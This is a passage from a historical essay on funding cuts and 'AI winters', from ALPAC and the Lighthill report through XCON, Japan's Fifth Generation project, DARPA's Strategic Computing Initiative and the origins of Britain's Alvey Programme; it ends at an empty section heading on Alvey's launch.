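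Richard See (1964) counted about ten machine translation projects in the United States, most of them at universities. By Hutchins's account, several had ended or lost their funding before ALPAC reported in 1966. The Washington and Michigan projects ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, while Georgetown's, which ALPAC criticised most directly, had received no money since 1963. Wayne State's project continued until 1972 and Texas's until 1975.

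ALPAC's figures stop in 1965 and Hutchins gives no totals for the following years, so the size of the later drop is uncertain, but people in the field agreed that it was large. Lehmann (1978), who had led the Texas project, wrote that progress "virtually ceased". Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, described the "virtual elimination" of government support but called the reduction timely, because the existing programs had used up most of what the computers and linguistics of the day could offer. Machine translation also dropped out of people's training. Jonathan Slocum, who was well educated in language processing, recalls in *Later Years* that he knew "virtually nothing" about machine translation when Texas hired him to run its revived project in January 1979.

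Some users were happier with machine translation than its sponsors were. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists regularly read uncorrected translations from Russian. An official there told Nelson that these were no cheaper than human translations but arrived much sooner, "although no one is raving about the grammatical beauty". Slocum (1985) noted that private firms went on selling systems based on 1960s technology. ALPAC had looked only at what the American government needed from Russian documents, so it gave little weight to demand elsewhere.

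ALPAC's forecast was still good. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation of general scientific text, but admitted that nobody could rule out a sudden success. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, told Nelson that freely usable machine translation would arrive within four or five years, but it did not. Victor Yngve, then at MIT, had told the committee that fully automatic translation would come some day, but that it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would get the knowledge they lacked.

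Machine translation fits the definition of a winter better than anything else in this period. Sponsors had expected a working product, did not get one, and stopped paying. But ALPAC sped up a decline that had already begun, and much of its case was that human translators were plentiful and cheap, which was true regardless of how good the programs were.

### Congress and military research

Many accounts also blame a law that stopped ARPA from funding research without a direct military use. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh dates this law to 1973, but the statutes are earlier and set two different limits.

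Congress passed the strict version on 19 November 1969, as section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969). It barred the Department of Defense from using money authorised by that act for research that lacked "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The act covered the 1970 financial year. Senator William Fulbright had introduced the clause, and The Harvard Crimson's *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969) called it the Fulbright Amendment. It later became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, who pressed for its enforcement.

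Less than a year later, on 7 October 1970, Congress replaced it with a much looser limit. Under section 204 of *Public Law 91-441* (1970), a project needed only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", and the Secretary of Defense decided whether it had one. This limit applied to defence money from any act, so it did not expire with the year's budget. The notes to the *2020 US Code* (2020) trace the standing rule on defence research to this section. Congress passed another defence authorisation act, *Public Law 93-155* (1973), in November 1973, which may help to explain the confusion over dates, but the limit had been law for three years by then.

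Mansfield had high hopes for the strict version. Physics Today reported his claim that the department had spent $400 million in a year on research unconnected with its mission. Officials replied that this was the total for fairly basic research, much of which was relevant to military needs. The clause worried physicists. Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970) described the department as going further than the law required by applying the test to money left over from earlier years.

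At Mansfield's request, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked what had happened. Its report, *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, found that the army, navy and air force had reviewed about 6,600 projects and disqualified 434. The disqualified projects with money from the 1970 budget accounted for $8.8 million of it, or about 2% of the research funds available. The navy dropped a 14-year project on preventing tooth decay, for example, because most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit.

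The department had given no guidance on what "direct and apparent" meant, so the results depended on who reviewed each project. Army field offices rejected 28 projects with 1970 funds, and army headquarters restored 14 of them. The navy disqualified five of 200 general physics projects in its first reviews and 47 in its final reviews.

ARPA, which paid for most American AI research, disqualified no projects under section 203. It read the law broadly, and GAO doubted some of its decisions, including one to keep a $9.6 million project on computer tools for behavioural science. The lack of disqualifications is strong evidence that section 203 did not directly close the AI laboratories' projects in 1970, when its test was strictest.

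The law could still have affected later funding. The $8.8 million understates the effect on the armed services, since they funded projects a year at a time and would probably have renewed many of those they dropped. Managers also now had to write down the military purpose of each project in plain language, which was easier for a missile guidance study than for a laboratory that had never promised a product. Haigh writes that ARPA attached more conditions to its money as the decade went on. Congress had also said in 1970 that a larger share of basic research should go through the NSF, which had never been a major funder of AI.

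Even if these changes hurt AI researchers a lot, they don't fit the definition of a winter well. Congress acted because its members feared that the military had too much influence over universities during the Vietnam War, and it would have passed the same law even if every AI program had worked perfectly.

### Speech Understanding Research

DARPA's Speech Understanding Research programme, which ran from 1971 to 1976 and cost about $15 million, is an odder case because the researchers met their target and still lost their funding. A study group under Allen Newell had set the target in advance. A system had to accept connected speech from several cooperative speakers, using a 1,000-word vocabulary and a restricted grammar, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of their sentences. It also had to take no more than a few times the length of the speech to process it, on a computer capable of 100 million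 instructions a second, which was much faster than the participants' machines.

Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon, met the target in 1976. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and understood about 95% of the test sentences. Systems from two other contractors, BBN and the System Development Corporation, understood fewer than half of theirs, though on different tasks.

Harpy's designers avoided most of the combinatorial explosion by deciding beforehand what a speaker could say. They compiled the grammar, the vocabulary and the pronunciation of each word into a single network of about 15,000 states, where each complete path was a permitted sentence. As sounds came in, the program followed the most promising paths in parallel and dropped any that scored much worse than the best one. This met the target's speed requirement, which assumed a hypothetical computer, but the real computer took several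 minutes to process a few seconds of speech.

DARPA declined to renew the work. George Heilmeier, who became the agency's director in 1975, wanted AI projects to have a clear military use, and Carnegie Mellon's Harpy did not yet offer one. Popular histories often say that DARPA cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year in 1974 because officials had wanted pilots to be able to talk to their aircraft and felt cheated when they got a system that needed words in a fixed order. That date is hard to reconcile with Harpy's demonstration in 1976, at the end of the five years originally planned.

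The story that officials felt cheated may still be partly true. The target included a restricted grammar from the beginning, so nobody had broken a formal promise. But a program can meet such a target without coming close to understanding a pilot who phrases an order in his own way, and an official who had expected that level of understanding would have been disappointed even by a success. Harpy was also a better investment than it looked in 1976. Later speech recognisers used the same kind of search through a network, and DARPA returned to the subject in the 1980s.

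### Britain after the Lighthill report

The Science Research Council kept funding AI after the Lighthill report. It supported work close to automation separately from work close to psychology and biology, but made no part of the council responsible for category B, the general work on robots and problem solving that lay between them. This hurt Edinburgh most, because Donald Michie's group had put so much of its effort into category B.

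Michie had little influence over the decision. According to Agar, Brian Flowers, the council's chairman, planned to lead a group himself after receiving the report. Its members included Lighthill, Roger Needham and Stuart Sutherland, but nobody from Edinburgh. Michie learned at least some of what Flowers told the council because a contact sent him a copy of the first 35 pages.

In 1974 Edinburgh reorganised, moving most of its AI researchers into a Department of Artificial Intelligence under Bernard Meltzer and leaving Michie with a small research unit of his own. Work on Freddy, a robot that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts, ended within a few years. Christopher Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex.

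In the November 1982 letter that described Michie moving "to the sidelines", Lighthill also claimed that the new structure had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", and said the university's principal could confirm this. He blamed the departures of Longuet-Higgins and Richard Gregory on the earlier difficulties in Michie's department.

Lighthill was defending his own report, but he had some evidence. In 1977 David Warren of Edinburgh produced a fast compiler for Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and AI researchers in many countries adopted it. It ran on a DECsystem-10, from the same line as the PDP-10 Edinburgh had been asking for before Lighthill's visit. But "flourish" was too strong. A month before Lighthill's letter, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had reviewed British AI and recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.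 Needham had agreed with Lighthill in 1973, so he was unlikely to be taking Michie's side.

Edinburgh and Sussex were already the two main centres of British AI before the Lighthill report, and few other universities had an AI group to lose. The common claim that support ended at all but two or three universities, usually Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex, therefore makes the loss sound larger than it was. It also leaves out places where work continued. Robert Kowalski moved from Edinburgh to Imperial College London in the mid-1970s and built up a group in logic programming there, and researchers at Cambridge continued to work on language. The British AI society held conferences at Sussex in 1974 and Edinburgh in 1976.

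The claim is about grants, but the histories that repeat it seldom give amounts. Only the council's yearly awards to AI groups would show how far spending fell and whether robotics lost more funding than other work. Without those figures, the safest conclusion is that Britain's largest AI laboratory lost its leader's programme and much of its standing, while AI research continued at a modest level in several places.

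### Haigh's case that there was no first winter

Haigh argues that the 1970s were a period of growth for AI. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which was the main place for American researchers to exchange news and abstracts. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership therefore grew about 19% a year before the Lighthill report and 23% a year after it, during what were supposedly the worst years of the winter.

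Computing was also growing, but much more slowly. The ACM grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, by which time one member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

Haigh gives other evidence of the same kind. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s, after a pause in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international conference in 1977, and American researchers set up their own national association in 1979. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the slides for a 2023 talk, Haigh adds that a run of textbooks appeared in the 1970s and AI became part of the ordinary computer science curriculum. He thinks the idea of a first winter comes more from online summaries than from historical research.

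The membership figures are good evidence of interest in the field. People do not usually pay to join a group in a subject they think is finished, and membership probably would not have nearly tripled if disappointment had spread through the profession. The figures also help correct the memoirs' bias towards the big ARPA laboratories.

SIGART's membership figures are much weaker evidence about money, because a student or a company programmer could join without ever holding a research grant. More members can even mean less money for each of them. If American funding for AI had stayed level in dollars from 1973 to 1978 while the number of researchers grew as fast as SIGART, each researcher would have ended up with about 35% as many dollars. Consumer prices rose by nearly half over the same years, so those dollars would have bought only about a quarter of what a researcher's share bought in 1973.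 Nobody has shown that this happened, but SIGART's figures would be the same if it had.

The group was also mostly American, so its growth is no guide to Michie's prospects in Edinburgh.

The best argument for a winter starts with the field's dependence on DARPA, which the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) also describes. If DARPA became stricter, a large part of the field's income became less secure, no matter how many people from elsewhere were joining SIGART. Haigh accepts that any slowdown would have hit the elite laboratories hardest. The field also lost prestige. After Newell and Simon won the Turing Award in 1975, no AI researcher won it for another 19 years, while nine theorists did.

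But income can become less secure without falling sharply, and the elite laboratories do not seem to have been collapsing. MIT, Stanford, SRI and Carnegie Mellon still dominated the 1977 conference. Awards are a poor measure of the field's condition at the time, since they often honour work from decades earlier. Showing that American AI as a whole went through a winter would require yearly spending figures for DARPA, the NSF and the armed services, with a large drop that officials attributed to poor results. The usual evidence is separate cuts to translation in the 1960s and speech in 1976, and a law passed between them that had nothing to do with results.

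The evidence favours Haigh on interest in AI and leaves the question of funding partly open. "Winter" is a fair word for American machine translation after 1966, and perhaps for British robotics after 1973, but it is misleading for AI as a whole between 1974 and 1980.

### How much the Lighthill report caused

In Britain, Lighthill and Michie both thought that the report had mattered, though they agreed on almost nothing else. Lighthill took credit for the new arrangements at Edinburgh, and Michie blamed the report for splitting the field. Their agreement is better evidence than either man's word alone. But the report was not the only cause of the changes, since Michie's department already had enemies in the university and the council already had doubts about AI. Lighthill gave both institutions a respectable reason to do what some people in them already wanted, and he probably made the changes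 quicker and harsher.

The dates rule out most of the effects abroad that people attribute to Lighthill. American agencies were cutting funding for machine translation by the early 1960s, and Congress passed its limits on military research in 1969 and 1970, before Flowers had written to Lighthill. The speech programme continued for three years after the report came out and ended on schedule. The American researchers who protested to Flowers did not depend on him for their grants. Haigh considers it unclear whether the report set off any wider collapse. It may have given sceptical officials in Washington something to quote, but they had reasons unrelated to it for wanting more practical results.

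## Expert systems and the collapse of the late 1980s

Expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow field, brought AI customers outside government, which it had mostly lacked in the 1970s. Companies bought them throughout the 1980s, and governments on three continents started large computing programmes that relied on similar ideas. By the early 1990s much of this support had gone. This slump fits the definition of an AI winter much better than the 1970s do, though it was less complete than people often assume.

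### How an expert system works

An expert system keeps its rules separate from the program that uses them, called the inference engine. Each rule has the form "if these conditions hold, do this". A working memory holds the facts of the current case. The inference engine looks for a rule whose conditions match those facts, carries out the rule's action, and looks again. The action usually changes the working memory, so different rules may apply next time.

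Here is a made-up set of rules for checking an order for a computer:

1. If the order has a disk drive but no controller to run it, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no slot and some cabinet has a free one, put the controller there.
3. If a controller has no slot and every cabinet is full, add a cabinet.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and one cabinet, and other equipment already fills the cabinet. At first only rule 1 applies, so the program adds a controller. The controller needs a slot and none is free, so rule 3 applies and the program adds a second cabinet. That creates a free slot, so rule 2 applies and the program puts the controller in it. No rule applies any more, so the program stops.

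The facts determined the order in which the program used the rules (1, 3, 2), so in principle a programmer could add a fourth rule anywhere in the list. The program can also explain its results by going back through its steps. If the customer asks why there is a second cabinet, it can answer that the controller had no slot, and that the controller was there because the disk drive needed one.

This example works forwards from the facts. Mycin, a Stanford program for diagnosing blood infections, worked backwards. It started from a possible diagnosis and prompted the doctor for the facts that would support it. Its builders later removed the medical rules and kept the engine, so that other people could load it with rules about another subject.

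The people who wrote the rules called themselves knowledge engineers. According to Communications of the ACM, they interviewed an expert, wrote some rules, ran test cases, traced each mistake to the rules that caused it, and asked the expert what to change. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford work, maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a high-functioning professional.

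### XCON at Digital Equipment

The best-known commercial expert system was XCON, also called R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon built for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most orders were one of a kind, and staff had to check that the parts would work together. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this checking with ordinary programs.

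*R1* (McDermott, 1980) reported that a typical order had 90 components and that XCON applied about 1,000 rules to configure it, using two and a half minutes of computer time. On average, three rules could follow each rule applied. A blind search through 1,000 such steps would face 3^1000 paths, a number with 478 digits. XCON avoided nearly all of this search because the facts available at each step were almost always enough to identify a correct next step. It had to try alternatives only when placing certain modules in sequence. This was an answer to the combinatorial explosion, but it depended on a task that experts knew well enough to avoid searching.

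In late 1979 six experts checked XCON's work on 50 orders. They found 12 errors, all easy to fix, and DEC put the program into regular use, expecting it to get at least 90% of orders right before long. But McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* that from May to December 1980 factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Roughly two-fifths of the problems were bad input or misunderstandings, which leaves faults in XCON's rules or component data for something like a quarter of all orders. The 50-order test had been too small because, as McDermott explained, the program had processed only a tiny fraction of the orders that customers could place.

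| Date | Approximate number of rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Demonstration on simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | After experts corrected its mistakes on harder orders |
| June 1980 | 500 | After a rewrite that removed redundant rules |
| December 1980 | 850 | After new features and more corrections |
| 1984 | 2,500 | In use for all VAX-11 computers built in the United States |
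| 1987 | 6,200 | DEC is writing a successor in a new language |

When XCON had 250 rules, McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. The number of rules tripled within five months, and he noted with surprise that special situations had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Bar-Hillel had said something similar about the last 20% of translation. The later growth in rules is harder to interpret, because DEC kept giving XCON more tasks, including configuring other computers and laying out equipment in the customer's room.

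XCON probably paid for itself several times over at DEC. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the savings at $25 million a year, and Haigh quotes DEC's boast that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million. Both figures seem to come from DEC, and neither comes with a calculation. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. If each cost $150,000 a year, a guess on the high side, together they would have cost about $9 million a year. But a company with a tenth of DEC's orders might have needed nearly as many rules to save a tenth as much.

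### Why the approach stalled

Getting knowledge out of experts was slow because they did not realize how much they knew. McDermott found that they usually remembered a rule only when they saw XCON break it. They swore that they had told him everything about two parts of the task, so he wrote ordinary routines for those parts. They were wrong, and he later had to replace the routines. The program's purpose was also unclear. McDermott had designed XCON to add missing parts to incomplete orders, which were about a fifth of the total. In July 1980 a factory manager complained about this feature, since the factory built what it could of an incomplete order and asked the customer about the rest.

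Keeping the rules up to date was a bigger burden. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that XCON still performed well but was getting harder to change, and that about half of its 6,200 rules changed every year. That is about a dozen rules every working day. DEC could not finish updating them because it kept changing its products.

In theory, rules are easy to change one at a time, and McDermott found in 1980 that he could add whole new abilities while hardly touching the old rules. But rules affect each other through the working memory. Suppose DEC starts to sell a disk drive with a built-in controller. Rule 1 in the example above will still add a separate controller, and rule 3 may then add a cabinet to hold it. The customer is billed for two useless items, although nobody has changed either rule. Rule 1 is easy to correct when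 there are only three rules, but when there are 6,200, someone has to find every other rule that assumes disk drives need separate controllers.

Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, called maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. The company then set up a fourteen-week course for maintainers, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Few customers could afford anything similar. In Haigh's view, the market was ruined because companies had bought software to automate expertise and then found that they had to hire new experts to maintain it, at a time when AI specialists were scarce and expensive.

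Expert systems also failed outside the field their rules covered. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) explained in *Expert Systems* that most practical systems used "canned problem-solving tactics" instead of first principles. Systems that did reason from first principles took such small steps that they were usually too slow for large problems. A rule may tell a program to add a cabinet without any information about what a cabinet is. The program above would therefore configure a computer for a submarine without checking whether the second cabinet would fit through the hatch, and it has no rule for detecting that the task is outside its field.

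The most ambitious attempt to fix this was Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat started in the mid-1980s to write down everyday knowledge for a reasoning program. He estimated that entering an encyclopedia's worth would take 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn the rest by reading. The plan closely resembled the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed in 1960. Cyc has grown to 30 million rules and is still in business, but Haigh reports that Lenat did not achieve his larger vision, partly because nobody could make a single knowledge base consistent.

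### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build a new kind of computer for "knowledge information processing", which would draw conclusions from stored facts and rules. The researchers chose logic programming, in which a programmer states the facts and rules in logic and the computer works out what follows. They planned to spread that work over many processors. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers.

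Feigenbaum did a lot to turn this into an American emergency. According to *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018), Feigenbaum praised the project as an invited speaker in Tokyo in 1981, then went home and toured computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. In a 1983 book, he and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that Japan could become the dominant industrial power unless America mounted a large national project of its own. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT pointed out in a review that, according to American AI leaders, Japan's goals had nearly been achieved 25 years earlier.

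The threat was much smaller than it sounded, because the Fifth Generation project did not plan any commercial products, as Garvey also stresses in a later article. But the warning still prompted new research efforts in the United States and Europe. Thirteen American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. DARPA announced its Strategic Computing Initiative, the European Community began a $1.5 billion programme called ESPRIT, and Britain launched Alvey. Each programme then helped to justify the others.

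The Japanese researchers built much of what they had set out to build. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* lists five models of parallel machine, one with 512 processors. Shapiro (1992), a logic programming researcher who had followed the project from its early days, wrote in a June 1992 evaluation that it had reached its technological goals. The project's applications showed that logic programming was practical, but not that it was better than the alternatives. He blamed this mainly on the "artificial setup" in which researchers had written the applications, and thought that people who needed the programs should have developed them. As in earlier cases, a method had done well on problems that its supporters had chosen.

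The New York Times ran a harsher story that month, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The story reported that the project had missed many of its ambitious goals and that Japan's computer industry did not want the technology. The government was offering the software free to anyone, which the newspaper presented as a sign of defeat. Shapiro said that giving away the results had been the plan from the start. He seems to be right about that, but he and others who believed in the approach had also hoped for commercial applications, which had not arrived.

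Japan ran the project for eleven years instead of the planned ten, and by the end the government was starting another one, Real World Computing. Disappointment with the project affected what Japan funded next more than what it had already promised to fund.

### DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative

Strategic Computing ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion, not all of which went to AI. Its historians, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, write that it was meant to produce a machine that could see, hear, speak and think like a human. DARPA persuaded Congress to fund the programme by promising military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. By 1985 the programme had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions.

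Haigh writes that DARPA's plan rested on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use as soon as hardware improved. This was the first-step fallacy again, and DARPA based a ten-year budget on it. Hardware improved, but that did not make expert systems less brittle.

In 1987 Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office. He thought the agency should "surf" on the most promising technologies, and that AI was not the next wave. McCorduck wrote that Schwartz cut AI funding "deeply and brutally". At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up its flagship land vehicle, as Drew McDermott had imagined in a worst case he described in 1984. DARPA's leaders later shifted the programme towards high-performance computing for numerical work.

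Disappointment was the main reason for these cuts, although the Reagan administration was also reducing budgets. That makes them better evidence of a winter than the military research laws of 1969 and 1970. Some of the research had succeeded. Speech recognition went well, and later self-driving vehicles built on research at Carnegie Mellon. A logistics planner called DART helped the military to move equipment for the 1991 Gulf War. People often claim that DART alone repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. That is hard to check, but if DART repaid even a fraction of that amount, 1987 looks like a bad time to have cut funding.

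### Companies and Lisp machines

Private spending grew faster than either government programme. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook puts the AI industry at a few million dollars in 1980 and billions in 1988. Peter Hart, one of the inventors of A*, had left research to start an expert-system company, and he remembered that a new one seemed to appear every week. In the late 1980s, Time reported that IBM had 50 expert systems running and expected the number to double every year for the next few years. Du Pont had 200 and expected to have 2,000 by 1990.

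Part of the money went on computers built to run Lisp, the language American AI researchers mostly used. Lisp leaves many details, such as data types, to be worked out while a program is running, and it has to keep reclaiming unused memory. Ordinary computers of the early 1980s did both slowly. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., two companies that came out of MIT, sold workstations with processors designed for these tasks. A Symbolics machine could cost around $100,000.

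General-purpose workstations soon caught up with Lisp machines. Workstation makers sold many more machines, so they could spend more on improving each new processor, and programmers wrote better Lisp compilers for workstations. By the late 1980s a customer could run Lisp well enough on a much cheaper machine that also ran other software. Cagan, writing for Hewlett-Packard, described the company's "AI Workstation" as a software system. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, and Symbolics followed in 1993.

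Symbolics, which made Lisp machines, lasted six years after 1987, so popular histories exaggerate when they say, as they often do, that a half-billion-dollar market for the machines disappeared that year. More importantly, the failure of the Lisp machine companies is weak evidence about whether AI worked, because a customer could replace a Lisp machine with an ordinary workstation, keep the same expert system and save money. Falling prices ruined the hardware firms but helped users such as Du Pont, whose manager said the company had so many expert systems because software for personal computers was cheap.

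The market for expert-system software is a better test. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also started as a disputed academic idea and which start-ups brought to market at about the same time. Database companies such as Oracle became some of the largest in the world, while the expert-system companies mostly failed or changed their business. Databases also needed specialists, but nearly every large company had a use for a database.

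### How deep the winter was, and how long it lasted

Haigh calls the two decades after the late 1980s the real AI winter. His main evidence is how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appears in English-language books. The phrase became much more common in the 1980s, as did "expert systems", which at its peak was just as frequent. Both fell steeply in the 1990s. By 2010, mentions of AI were at less than a third of their peak and still falling. He adds that the Turing Award committees passed over AI every year from 1995 to 2010 and that conference attendance was slow to recover.

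These measures show a long decline in interest, but they do not cover what happened to the programs already in use. In early 1994, the Stanford University News Service's *Japan's use of artificial intelligence equals U.S* reported that thousands of expert systems were in routine use worldwide. The number was growing in both Japan and the United States, but faster in Japan. One Japanese maker of modular houses had invested about $3.5 million and estimated that it was saving $8 million a year. These findings came from a panel led by Feigenbaum, who had founded three companies in the field, so they were likely to be generous. But even he described the American situation as "good but getting worse". In *Tiger in a Cage*, Feigenbaum (1993) had already complained that general adoption was slow and linear when the benefits should have made it exponential, and admitted that he did not know why.

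AT&T provides evidence from people who were not selling the technology. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) described a program that did for telephone equipment roughly what XCON did for computers. Preparing a factory order for one product had taken seven to fourteen days by hand, and the program could do it at the push of a button. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's, so the engineers used a stricter way of writing down knowledge that caught many contradictions automatically. They had learned from XCON's maintenance problems and built a better system during the supposed winter.

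Later software of this kind was often called "business rules", so a count of the phrase "expert system" misses it. Banks and insurers use such software to decide on loans and claims, and some of it still relies on a matching method that Charles Forgy devised for OPS, the language in which XCON was written.

As a measure of research, the phrase "artificial intelligence" has the same problem. Haigh himself says that work on neural networks continued under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, because AI had come to mean symbolic AI. In 1986 a paper in *Nature* popularised backpropagation, which trains a network by working out how much each connection contributed to an error. By the late 1990s, a commercial system based on such a network was reading several million bank cheques a day. Speech recognition improved through statistical methods that learned from recordings. The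 Turing Award is also a less clear sign than Haigh suggests, since Leslie Valiant won the 2010 award partly for a mathematical theory of learning.

Haigh also allows that the winter may have been largely American and British. In South Korea, publications and funding for AI rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In the United States, AI became more secure as a university subject while its industry was failing. In 1991, the main computing societies published a model curriculum that made AI and robotics one of ten areas every computer science student should cover, although it gave them only nine hours of lectures.

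The winter's length depends on which of these one counts. Garvey puts the low point in 1996, when Deep Blue lost its first match to Kasparov, and the start of the thaw in 1997, when it won the second. Chess matches are a poor measure of a field's income, but another historian dates the end of the slump more than ten years later than Garvey does. DARPA's cuts and the start-up failures justify calling the years after 1987 a winter for symbolic AI in America, because money and interest both fell and disappointment was a major cause. The evidence that the winter lasted two full decades is mostly about how often people used the name "artificial intelligence". Someone who judged the field that way in 2005 would have concluded that it was still shrinking and missed the research on neural networks that revived it a few years later.

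## The Alvey Programme's origins, organisation and spending

The Alvey Programme was a five-year, £350 million programme of research in information technology, funded by the British government and British companies. The University of Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018), written by one of the programme's evaluators, puts the cost at about £940 million in 2018 money. The programme brought AI back into favour with British funders ten years after the Lighthill report, but under another name and as a small part of its work, which mostly concerned microchips and software.

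### From Tokyo to the Alvey committee

*Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987), a London School of Economics thesis based on interviews with 61 people, traces the Alvey Programme partly to a budget dispute at the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC), formerly the Science Research Council. The programme is usually described as Britain's answer to Japan's Fifth Generation project, but some of its supporters were looking for money before anyone went to Tokyo to learn about it. In September 1981 SERC's engineering board planned to cut spending on microelectronics research by a quarter over five years. Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC chaired the committee whose funding was at risk. He and David Thomas, of SERC's Rutherford Appleton Laboratory, decided the best defence was to propose a national programme that would need far more money. Donald Michie and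 Robert Kowalski had already been lobbying the same committee for a special programme in AI.

That month the Japanese government invited the Department of Industry to send observers to the launch of the Fifth Generation project in October. Six people went, among them Roger Needham, the Cambridge computer scientist who had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973. *The Bureaucratic Imperative* (Ringrose, 1994), another LSE thesis, reports that Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, had hoped for joint ventures between British and Japanese firms. Japanese officials were not interested, but they wanted British academics to join their research. The team came home "deeply shaken" by how advanced Japanese computing was, and worried that Britain would lose its best researchers.

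Clarke's need for money and the alarm about Japan both shaped a four-day workshop that he chaired in Abingdon in January 1982. All six travellers attended. The participants proposed spending £250 million over five years on a single goal, "intelligent knowledge based systems" (IKBS), and wanted the government to pay the full cost of long-range research.

At the end of the month, officials presented the plan to company directors at a hotel near Lord's cricket ground. The directors agreed that Britain needed a programme, but they did not want one that academics and civil servants had designed without them. They asked for an inquiry, and some suggested John Alvey, British Telecom's director of technology, as chairman. Alvey had spent much of his career in defence procurement, so the big electronics firms knew him well.

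The department announced his committee in April. At the first meeting, members noticed that the committee had no academics, although universities would do much of the research, and they invited Needham to join the next day. Brian Oakley, the secretary of SERC and a member of the committee, told Ringrose that there had been a "revolt against academics". GEC, Plessey and ICL, three of the largest firms in the industry, each had a seat.

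### Why the research had to be "pre-competitive"

Margaret Thatcher's government wanted to stop subsidising companies, so officials had to find a form of support that ministers would accept. According to Ringrose, ministers were willing to pay for basic research, which is not aimed at a particular product, but thought companies should pay for applied research themselves. If the programme covered only basic research, however, the Department of Education would control the money and the Department of Industry would have nothing to run.

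Industry officials therefore argued for pre-competitive research, which rival firms carry out jointly before any of them develops a product. A firm would have to work with another firm or a university, and the government would pay only half of the firm's costs. One official, Oscar Roith, called this "an ingenious solution".

Ringrose was testing a theory that civil servants compete for budgets, and officials interviewed ten years later may have exaggerated their own cleverness. But the account fits what other people noticed. In *The Alvey Programme*, a review of the memoir by Oakley and the journalist Kenneth Owen, Ostler (1990) complains that the book never explains where the collaboration rule came from. A prominent scientist told Keliher that nobody knew what "pre-competitive" meant, and the term's political origin would also explain why the Alvey report never defined it.

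The Ministry of Defence had a financial reason to join. It had been considering its own research programme on advanced chips, for which it would normally have paid all of the firms' costs, whereas under Alvey it would pay half.

The committee chose its subjects quickly. By his own account, which Ostler quotes, Alvey argued for about an hour that it should look at the market first, then gave in. The members organised the programme around technologies instead. Derek Roberts of GEC produced the section on chips by taking a paper he had helped write for ESPRIT, the European Community's programme, and removing the parts that mattered only to Siemens of Germany and Thomson of France.

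Officials also influenced the programme's size. Alvey first had about £100 million in mind, but members from the Department of Industry suggested tripling it.

### The SERC review and Lighthill's letter

SERC was getting separate advice on AI while the committee worked. In September 1982, SERC held a meeting to review research on IKBS. According to *Lighthill 1973 Report*, an online introduction to Lighthill's survey, SERC accepted the meeting's findings, which became the IKBS part of the Alvey Programme.

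The following month Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer completed the review for SERC that recommended upgrading Edinburgh. Agar lists both men among the people Lighthill had thanked in 1972. By then Needham had also been to Tokyo and Abingdon and sat on the Alvey committee, so one of Lighthill's allies took part in nearly every step of AI's return.

Lighthill gave his own opinion in the November letter to SERC in which he took credit for the changes at Edinburgh. He noted that Michie, who had lobbied for the new programme a year earlier, had accepted the university's offer of early retirement. He also complained about people who wanted AI "to dabble in the neurosciences" at the expense of British industry, even though the neurosciences were prospering and industry was not.

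Alvey suited Lighthill's preference for practical research because it put companies in most of the important positions. A funder could therefore support the programme without deciding that his report had been wrong. Much of the money Alvey offered AI was for the kind of work Lighthill had put in category A, advanced automation.

### The launch and the budget

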